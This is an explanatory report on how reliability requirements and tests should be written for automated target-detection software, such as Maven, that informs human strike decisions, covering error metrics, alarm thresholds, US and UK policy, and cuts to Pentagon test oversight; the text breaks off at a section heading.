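# Reliability standards for automated target detection that informs human targeting decisions

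## How a machine detection reaches the person who decides on a strike

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. The objects are mostly vehicles, weapons, buildings and people, and the data may be drone video, a satellite photograph, a thermal image or a radar return. Engineers call it aided target recognition (AiTR) when the output goes to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces want this software chiefly because they collect more imagery than their analysts can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a commercial comparison: one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the satellites Maxar was flying in 2022.

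A person may order a strike based on such a report. Whether that person has real control over the strike depends on how often the software is right, what the person knows about its errors, and what the person can still check.

The oldest measure in the field is the Johnson criteria, which engineers still use. John Johnson, who worked on night vision equipment for the US military, produced them in 1958 by estimating how much detail an image must contain before a human observer can detect a target or name it. During the 1990s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force turned to software, notably in a programme called MSTAR, which tried to identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images (pictures that a moving radar builds up from successive echoes). In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven to find and track objects and people in imagery from aircraft and satellites.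 Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place.

"Maven" now refers to both a programme and a piece of software. The programme produces detection models, work that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took on after a reorganisation in 2022. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for displaying data and acting on it. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) describes it as a package for all-source analysis, which combines satellite intelligence with readiness reports from friendly units and even social media posts. Detections are therefore one input among many. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes a March 2026 memorandum that ordered the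 Smart System moved to a permanent budget line. By September the system also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

### From the sensor to the screen

The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the usual ATR design, which has two stages. A prescreener searches the image for candidate objects, which are whatever differs from the background. A classifier then rejects clutter, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees that resembles a vehicle, and assigns the remaining candidates to categories. Many newer neural networks do both jobs in one pass.

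The system gives each candidate a numerical score for how strongly it resembles a target. It reports only objects that score above a set value, called the alarm threshold. A tank that scores just below the threshold produces no report, so an analyst who works only from the reports cannot correct the miss.

A detection report normally gives the object's position in the image, the matching latitude and longitude, a class label and some estimate of probability. In the Maven Smart System, the user sees a yellow box around the object in the satellite or drone picture. This picture may be of lower quality than the one the software processed. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of an ATR that receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the human viewer gets 30 frames a second at 8 bits. If an analyst cannot see what set off the alarm, the alarm may be false, or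 the analyst may have less information than the software received.

How well a reviewer can predict the classifier's mistakes depends on how it was built. In a hand-built detector, an engineer writes the rule, such as comparing the object with stored templates of a tank at many angles and reporting any match that scores above a set value. A reviewer can read that rule and work out some of the cases in which it will fail. For a learned detector, developers give a neural network thousands of images in which people have marked the targets, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until its output agrees with the marks. The trained network contains no readable rule for what counts as a tank. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on sand, the network may have come to depend partly on the sand, and a reviewer cannot expect to discover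 this by reading the weights. Somebody has to test the network on tanks that stand elsewhere and on sand without tanks. If separate networks identify an object's broad class and its exact type, their answers may also disagree, which a written hierarchy of rules would prevent.

### Four levels of recognition, and one tank

Engineers use the words detection, classification, recognition and identification for increasingly specific findings. If a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, is at the edge of a wood, detection means that the system reports an object of military interest there. Classification places the object in a broad category, such as tracked vehicles. Recognition determines that it is a tank rather than an armoured personnel carrier, and identification determines that the tank is a T-72.

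This is one common usage among several, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that each programme must define the terms for itself. In one US programme concerned with people on foot, "identified" meant that the person was carrying a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, it might mean giving the person's name. A supplier's promise of 90% identification is meaningless until the contract defines "identification".

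Johnson's figures show how far apart the levels lie. He measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark bar and a light bar side by side, and asked how many cycles had to fit across the target for observers to succeed half the time. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give his results as 1.0 cycle for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. (Johnson had no separate level for classification.) A later formula extends this to other amounts of detail. If N is the number of cycles across the target and N50 the number needed for 50% success, the probability of success, given unlimited time, is

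P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50).

If the sensor puts four cycles across the T-72, the formula gives an observer a better than 99% chance of detecting the vehicle, a 50% chance of recognizing it as a tank and about a 19% chance of identifying which tank it is. These figures are for people looking at a display, and Johnson knew that they would change with viewing angle and equipment. Sjaardema and colleagues add that such models rarely account for differences between observers. Software need not follow the same curve, but if the image lacks the detail that distinguishes two vehicles, no classifier can recover it from the image alone.

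Correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not establish whose tank it is, because some NATO armies have operated the T-72 too. A correct label is therefore not enough for positive identification, the military term for establishing, with the certainty the rules require, that an object is a lawful target.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha, Syria. Maven's software picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection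 gave no information about who was inside.

### Counting the errors

A tester sorts a detector's results into four groups. The numbers below are invented and describe a test in which the software examined 10,000 objects, 100 of them real targets, in imagery covering 500 square kilometres.

| | Reported as a target | Not reported | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Something else | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
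| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

A table that compares what the objects were with what the system reported them to be is called a confusion matrix. Detection probability is the share of real targets that the system reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. This figure means little by itself, because software that reported every pixel as a target would score 100%. The false alarm rate is the number of wrong reports per stated unit, here 2 per 100 non-targets examined, or about 0.4 per square kilometre. A buyer comparing two systems needs to check that both suppliers used the same unit.

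Precision is the share of the system's reports that are correct, here 90 out of 288, or 31%. The detector finds nine targets in ten, but roughly two of every three boxes on the analyst's screen are wrong. Precision is this low because only 1% of the objects examined are real targets, a share called the base rate. If the same detector searched an area with 10 targets among 10,000 objects, it would report about 9 of them along with about 200 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 4%.

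With more than two categories, such as tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier, the matrix has more rows and columns, and testers can also measure the share of objects that the classifier names correctly. They often calculate this share only over objects that the system has already detected. Suppose that the system detects 90 of 100 targets and the classifier correctly names 63 of those 90. The supplier can truthfully advertise 90% detection and 70% correct classification, but the system finds and correctly names only 63% of the targets. A higher threshold can even raise the classification figure, because the system no longer detects the faint objects and the remaining ones are easier to name.

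All these figures describe performance on one set of test data. They predict performance in the field only to the extent that field conditions resemble those in the test.

### From the screen to the commander

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) follows the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. Soldiers identify and locate the objects, narrow them down to lawful and valid targets, and rank them. The chain of command approves a strike request, a firing unit carries out the strike, and analysts examine the damage.

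Most of the judgement goes into narrowing down which detected objects to strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as an entity or object that a force considers for possible engagement, and says that a target matters only if it bears on the commander's objectives. A correctly identified tank may therefore not be worth a strike, or may be more useful to watch. Once someone nominates a target, Joint Chiefs of Staff standards require vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind the nomination, and validation, which checks whether a strike would serve the objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targeting specialists match a weapon to the target, measure its coordinates precisely and estimate collateral damage, three tasks that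 the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) groups as advanced target development. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's six-phase targeting cycle, the commander's decision is the fourth phase, after target development and the analysis of available weapons.

That order suits deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that a force identifies too late to include in the plan. A vehicle that turns up in live video will often be a dynamic target, and the staff must then answer the same questions in whatever time they have.

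Several of these checks start from the detector's label once an analyst has accepted it. The clearest example is a collateral damage estimate, which covers the civilians and buildings around the target and assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If earlier reviewers mistook a family car for a military vehicle, the estimate does not count the people inside as civilians. Even careful later checks therefore cannot replace the analyst's review of the original image.

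The Maven Smart System brings most of this sequence into one interface. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. CSIS maintains that the software can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. It reports that about 20 people matched the output of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, but it gives no error rates. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, assuming that everyone did nothing else and no decision needed a second person to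 review it.

Information about how a target was found can also get lost as the target is passed along. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief said that machine learning had helped to find them. One strike killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first told reporters there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology chief had described. Without a record of how each target was found, nobody can determine whether a bad detection led to a bad strike.

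### Detectors, person-scoring systems and target databases

Press reports on "AI targeting" often fail to distinguish between three kinds of system that fail in different ways. A detector finds objects in imagery, and its typical errors are missing a tank or mislabeling a tractor. A person-scoring system rates individuals using data such as their contacts or movements. One example is Israel's Lavender, which according to Airwars listed people by their apparent links to Hamas. Such a system can identify a person correctly and still be wrong about their role. A target database stores records of places and things that somebody has already assessed. A record that was correct when an analyst wrote it may be wrong now, and a better detector may not help, because a warehouse that has become a shelter can look much the same from above.

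Detectors need tests on representative imagery, systems that score people need scrutiny of how they infer membership from data, and databases need dated entries and fresh checks. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) discusses the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, alongside the Pentagon's plans for AI. After a strike like that, investigators have to establish which kind of system was involved, if any, before they can say what reliability figure would have mattered.

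Maven was originally built for automated detection, and it still contains detectors. The Maven Smart System also manages target records. CSIS lists target management among its baseline capabilities, and *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco 2026), an Army account of the system's use in an exercise, mentions an accompanying application called Target Workbench. The same map may therefore show a box that the software drew a few seconds ago and a record that an analyst entered years before. The six capabilities that CSIS lists from Palantir's documentation do not include person-scoring, but that list is not exhaustive. A former Maven technology chief has said that the system's language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, which goes beyond finding a vehicle in a picture.

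## Writing the reliability requirement

A supplier's promise that a detector is "90% accurate" guarantees very little. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI in the US military, defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications over a specific dataset. In the invented test of 10,000 objects described above, the detector correctly classified 90 targets and 9,702 other objects, so its accuracy was 97.9%, even though about two in three of its reports were wrong. Software that never reported a target would have been 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the objects were not targets.

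A reliability requirement is useful only if a detector can fail it. Before the test, the buyer has to write down which results would count as failure, in enough detail that two testers with the same imagery would reach the same verdict.

### What the buyer has to specify

The requirement starts with a list of object classes, because every other measurement depends on it. The list has to include civilian objects that resemble the targets. A tank detector tested on empty desert will produce few false alarms, but testers can't tell from that result how it handles tractors, excavators, buses or lorries with covered loads. These look-alikes also need their own error limits, because a single error rate gives all mistakes equal weight. Mistaking a T-72 for an armoured personnel carrier may change the choice of weapon, while mistaking a bus for one may kill the passengers.

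The list also needs an "unknown" class. A classifier that must choose among three military vehicles will assign a combine harvester to one of the three. Allowing "unknown" fixes this, but it also lets a supplier raise the classification score by having the software answer only the easy cases. One workable rule is to count "unknown" on a real tank as a detection without recognition, and to cap how often this may happen. The tester then adds vehicle types that were absent from the training images, for which "unknown" is the right answer.

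The requirement also needs a rule for deciding whether a report matches a real object. Researchers usually compare the box the software drew with the box a person drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A common rule accepts a match when this ratio is at least 0.5. Seen from directly above, a T-72's hull is about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. If the software draws a box of the right size but 2 metres too far forward, the ratio is 0.56 and the tester records a hit. At 2.5 metres, the ratio is 0.47 and the tester records both a miss and a false alarm. An analyst who is going to look at the picture anyway would hardly notice the difference, so a looser rule, such as accepting any report within 10 metres of the vehicle, may suit an advisory detector better. The contract must also specify how to score two boxes on one tank, or one box around two tanks.

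Video also raises the question of whether to count frames or vehicles. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second. If the software marks it in 30 of them, it has found 10% of the tank images and 100% of the tanks. The same choice affects false alarms. At that frame rate, one false alarm per thousand frames comes to 108 an hour.

A false alarm rate per object examined has a different weakness, because the supplier partly controls how many objects the software examines. The example detector raised 198 false alarms on 9,900 non-targets, a rate of 2%. Suppose the supplier loosens the prescreener so that it passes on another 90,000 rocks and shadows, all of which the classifier rejects. The rate falls to 0.2%, but the analyst still sees 198 false alarms. A rate per square kilometre or per hour of video is harder to manipulate and reflects the analyst's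 workload better.

All the figures must also come from one alarm threshold, fixed before the test. Otherwise a supplier can quote the detection probability at a low threshold and the false alarm rate at a high one.

The requirement should specify the operating conditions just as precisely: which sensor, from what height and angle, in what light and weather, over what ground, and whether the vehicles are in the open, under nets or partly behind trees. The detector should have to pass separately in each important combination of these conditions. The contract also needs a confidence level, because a detector can score well by luck. One that finds 75% of targets on average will find at least 18 out of 20 in about one test in eleven.

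Finally, the buyer needs to know how well analysts already perform without the software. Where an observer has only an even chance of recognizing a tank, as in the Johnson example above, software that recognized 60% of tanks from the same imagery would be an improvement, and a demand for 95% might be impossible to meet. A fair test compares analysts who have the detector with equally trained analysts who do not, giving both groups the same imagery and the same time. The requirement also needs absolute limits, because a detector could outperform tired analysts and still report far too many buses as troop carriers.

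The specification below is for a detector that searches aerial imagery for armoured vehicles. Its figures are invented, and a real programme would derive them from its mission.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Targets | Tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns |
| Non-targets in the test | Buses, lorries, tractors, excavators, wrecks and decoys |
| Detection probability | At least 90% of target vehicles, each counted once per pass of the aircraft |
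| False alarm rate | At most 0.2 per square kilometre searched |
| Civilian vehicles | At most 1 in 200 reported as a target |
| "Unknown" | At most 10% of detected targets; at least 80% of vehicle types absent from training |
| Match | Report within 10 metres of the vehicle; a second report on the same vehicle is a false alarm |
| Conditions | Day and night; open ground, woodland edge and town; with and without camouflage nets |
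| Confidence | 95% for each limit, in each combination of conditions |
| Human baseline | Analysts find more targets with the detector than without it, in the same time, and wrongly nominate no more civilian vehicles |
| Version | One software version and one alarm threshold, both fixed before the test |

The detector in the earlier example would fail despite its 97.9% accuracy. It produced 0.4 false alarms per square kilometre, twice the limit. Its detection rate would also fall short, because 90 detections out of 100 support a claim of only about 84% at 95% confidence.

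### Why one number cannot rank two detectors

Buyers like a single score because it lets them put competing products in order. The order can depend on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose that two detectors, again invented, have these detection probabilities at the same false alarm rate:

| | Open ground | Woodland edge | Average with 80% of targets in the open | Average with 80% at the woodland edge |
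|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector A | 97% | 62% | 90% | 69% |
| Detector B | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Detector A has the higher average if the tester collected most of the imagery over open ground. An enemy who learns that aircraft are searching for its tanks will move them under trees, where detector B is much better. The averages for mostly open and mostly wooded imagery are both correct, but a buyer who sees only one cannot know that the other would reverse the ranking.

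A performance curve carries more information than an average. The most common is the receiver operating characteristic, which plots detection probability against false alarm rate as the alarm threshold moves. Two detectors' curves can cross. When analysts can tolerate one false alarm in ten square kilometres, the first detector may find 85% of targets and the second 70%, but when they can tolerate twenty in the same area, the first may find 92% and the second 97%. Some evaluators reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which gives credit for performance at thresholds that no unit would use. Each curve also applies to only one set of conditions, and a plain detection curve does not show which civilian objects caused the false alarms. A buyer can rank two detectors only after choosing the conditions, the tolerable false alarm rate and the errors that matter most.

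### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers a detector that only advises

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the best-known US rule on military autonomy, requires realistic testing during development (developmental testing) and later with representative users and conditions (operational testing). The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. This applies however the military bought the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's own testers oversee the programme. Section 3 also requires rigorous tests of weapons that use AI, although it leaves the method open and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* states that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

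The directive also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning is still disputed. Some supporting duties are more concrete. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them clear feedback on the system's status. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must keep reviewing whether operators and commanders understand its limitations under realistic conditions.

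All of this applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous *weapon systems*. The directive covers a detector built into the sights of an armed vehicle, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets and cue them to an operator who makes the selection. It is much less clear whether the directive covers a detector that runs on a server and draws boxes around detected objects for intelligence analysts. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes unarmed platforms, which seems to include a surveillance drone that supplies the video. If an analyst accepts a detection and another unit later sends an aircraft, the weapon is most naturally the aircraft and its bomb rather than the detector.

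A lawyer could still argue that the directive covers targeting software as "related equipment". Its definition of "weapon system", taken from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, includes the related equipment, services and personnel that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. The narrower reading, which excludes the software, seems more likely, but the text is ambiguous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds a similar gap for AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders, and notes that AI already advises on parts of the targeting process before anyone aims a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

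Even if the directive covers an advisory detector, the detector would not need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. Three of them must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must do so again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The practical benefit of coverage would be a clear duty to test the detector realistically and train its users.

### What the test manual requires

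Manual 5000.101 covers even a detector that only advises. It applies to AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon buys through its acquisition system, and it defines these to include any software or tool that operates even partly using AI, so the detector need not be part of a weapon. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces most detectors, and excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. In a product such as the Maven Smart System, it could therefore apply to the model that finds a vehicle but not to the language model that summarizes thousands of detections.

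The manual's most valuable rule requires two test sets. Developers and testers share the first, so that both evaluate the model consistently. The second must be independent, with no image or other instance in common with the data used in development, and testers must withhold it from the developers. It must also represent the conditions of use and include examples unlike those in training. Without a withheld set, a supplier could keep adjusting a model until it did well on the images meant to expose its weaknesses.

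The programme's test strategy must report accuracy, precision and recall (the manual's word for detection probability), along with other measures suited to the mission. Software can score well on accuracy by never raising an alarm if targets are rare, but its recall would then be zero. Testers must evaluate the consequences of errors as well as their number. They must also examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The manual requires testing the model inside the complete system with its human users, but testing the model by itself is optional. The test organizations must also work with the programme manager to get contractual access to the developer's training data, models and methods, because the buyer may not be able to get access later if the contract omits it.

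The Department of Defense's companion instruction, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), applies to weapons and equipment generally. It requires test planning to start alongside the plan for buying the system, so that testers can help write "measurable and testable" requirements. It also calls for testing with trained operators in the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers guidance on the earlier tests done during development.

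Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Manual 5000.101 sets a numerical pass mark, such as a minimum detection probability, a maximum false alarm rate or a required precision. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it states no thresholds. It also refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without defining them. Under the manual, developers retrain a model until it reaches the performance "defined during the requirements management process", which leaves the figure to each programme. That process changed on 15 January 2026, when a new joint requirements process replaced the long-standing one, known as JCIDS, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Johnson's 50% is only a reference point, not a pass mark.

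Software that searches a desert for tank columns needs different reliability limits from software that looks for a rifle in a crowded street, so a single figure would not suit every detector. An enemy could also use published limits to learn where a detector is weak. But if the limits stay inside the programme, nobody outside it can tell whether the buyer set a demanding standard or one that the product had already met. The Pentagon could publish the form of the specification (the classes, units, match rule and confidence level) and keep the values secret.

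### Britain, NATO and the accreditation of models

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, from office software to weapons, so it covers an advisory detector even though the detector is not a weapon. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams to manage and record a system's risks throughout its life. It sets no single detection probability, since one figure could hardly suit everything it covers.

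NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are shorter and more general. The principle on reliability requires explicit, well-defined uses, with testing and assurance within those uses throughout a system's life. The US directive has almost the same sentence. The words "within those uses" matter for a detector because they imply that testing a model on desert imagery provides no assurance for its use in a city. They do not specify how different a place must be to count as a new use.

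In June 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's detection models, announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models that analyse imagery and maps. The scheme is meant to give the agency a standard way to judge how developers built a model and how robust it is. This could help an analyst who now has no easy way to compare two models. However, the announcement gave no minimum score for accreditation. Analysts also need to know which conditions the test covered, for example that a model passed on daytime satellite images of parked vehicles but nobody tested it on snow. Otherwise, seeing the word "accredited" on a screen could lead them to trust the model more than the test justified.

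### The revision of Directive 3000.09 and the argument over speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, although it may have issued one without announcing it.

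Trump justifies faster fielding by arguing that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum also says that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months and that the United States has to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told the same outlet that he was not especially worried about a revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys.

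Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the order. Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze how changes might increase the danger to US troops. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, which might lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. He argued that an adversary who understood this could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire that results from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", a question that addresses the gap in the 2023 text. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS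 the week after he sent the letter. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

That reply does not answer Gallego's question about recommendations. An operator can be fully responsible for a strike and still have no idea how often the detector mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The argument for speed is stronger. If a detector helps analysts find more targets and misidentify fewer civilians, each month of delay means more missed targets and more misidentified civilians. But the Pentagon can only know whether it helps by comparing analysts who have the software with analysts who do not, so the strongest case for quick fielding depends on a test. Trump's memorandum calls for rigorous testing. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required,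 without failure, under given conditions", and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Someone still has to specify what performance is required and under what conditions.

Congress has considered putting some of these rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The draft would write the directive's review process into statute, specify testing criteria, require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

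### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, wrote Manual 5000.101. Congress created the office in 1983 to provide independent oversight of weapons testing. The military services run most operational tests, but the office approves the test plans of major programmes and others on its oversight list, and reports to Congress on the results.

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His reasons, given in a Department of Defense memo titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, that those functions impeded rapid deployment, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.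 He also ended the office's contractor support, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

Reports differ on the office's earlier size. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a total staff of 94 when Hegseth announced the cut. By either count, the office lost about half or more of its staff.

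The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and they told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The loss of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff who gave these views had just lost most of their colleagues, and GAO did not identify any weapon that had gone into service with a hidden defect as a result. Still, detectors are hard for an overstretched reviewer to assess, because noticing that a test set was too easy requires an understanding of both machine learning and the sensor.

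The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and the office had decided that others no longer needed its attention. The staff worried more about the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding, which they thought the services could use to avoid some tests. As of February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter from members of the congressional armed services committees released in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

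In the same letter, the members of Congress complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. For decades, outsiders could learn from those reports that a weapon had done badly in testing. The members asked Hegseth to restore the reports and to explain what analysis had supported the cuts.

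## Setting the alarm threshold

A buyer who wants one alarm threshold fixed before the test still has to choose its value. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, because the detector scores some tractors as more tank-like than some tanks. Reducing both missed targets and false alarms requires a better detector, a clearer image or another look at the object.

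Suppose that software searching for mobile missile launchers examines 1,000,000 objects, and 200 of them are real launchers. Its detection probability is 0.90, and it raises one false alarm for every 1,000 other objects. It therefore reports 180 launchers and about 1,000 other things (999,800 divided by 1,000). Precision is 180 out of 1,180, or about 15%. In general,

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

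where d is the detection probability, f the false alarm rate per non-target and b the base rate. If only 20 of the million objects are launchers, the same detector finds 18 of them among the same 1,000 or so false alarms, and precision falls to about 2%. An analyst who moved from a heavily armed region to a quiet one might think that the software had broken, although it was working exactly as before.

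For 90% precision with 200 launchers, the 180 correct reports can have only 20 false alarms among them. That is about one false alarm per 50,000 other objects, a fiftyfold improvement. Raising the threshold will not achieve it, because launchers drop out along with the false alarms. The invented figures below show what might happen to this detector at four settings. (A reviewer would then remove some of the false alarms, and perhaps some launchers too.)

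| Alarm threshold | Launchers reported, of 200 | False alarms | False alarm rate | Precision | Review time at one minute per report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 90 | 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 82% | 2 hours |
| 0.80 | 140 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 4 hours |
| 0.50 | 180 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 20 hours |
| 0.20 | 190 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2% | 170 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20 finds ten more launchers and adds 150 hours to the analysts' work, or about 15 hours for each additional launcher.

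### Two curves drawn from the same settings

These four settings are points on the detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has the false alarm rate on its horizontal axis. How steeply the curve climbs depends on how clearly targets stand out from the background, which *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) expresses as a signal-to-noise ratio. When targets are rare, small differences in the false alarm rate can greatly change precision, but they are hard to see on the usual plot. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and is 10 centimetres long, the 0.95 and 0.50 settings both lie within a tenth of a millimetre of the left-hand edge, yet one gives 82% precision and the other 15%. Engineers can make the difference visible by using a logarithmic axis or ending the axis at a low false alarm rate. In an Army example from *Review of current aided/automatic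 target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), the axis stops at 0.001.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (detection probability). It drops when targets become rarer, whereas the ROC curve does not change as long as the targets and the other objects look the same as before.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding small plastic mines in drone imagery with 272 bands of colour. On a scene of about 5.9 million pixels, one standard method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.994, where 1 is perfect, but its average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, was only 0.043. Cropping the scene to the part that held these mines raised average precision to 0.523 but left the ROC area at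 0.994, so a buyer who saw only the ROC area would have thought the two results equally good. The crop had removed most of the background, including ground markers that the software had mistaken for mines.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the rarity of targets does not by itself make the area under the precision-recall curve a better score than the area under the ROC curve, although many engineers conclude that it does. Suppose that a detector scores a tractor slightly higher than a tank, and a developer corrects the order. The correction raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever the pair was in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more if the pair was near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a user who acts only on the highest scores better than one who most fears missing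 a faint target. It can also favour groups in which targets are common. If a buyer pooled imagery of an armoured base and a town, a developer might raise the score mainly by improving results at the base. This example is an extrapolation, because the paper's experiments used simulated, medical, census and legal data. Neither area determines which threshold the buyer should use.

### How radar adjusts the threshold to the ground

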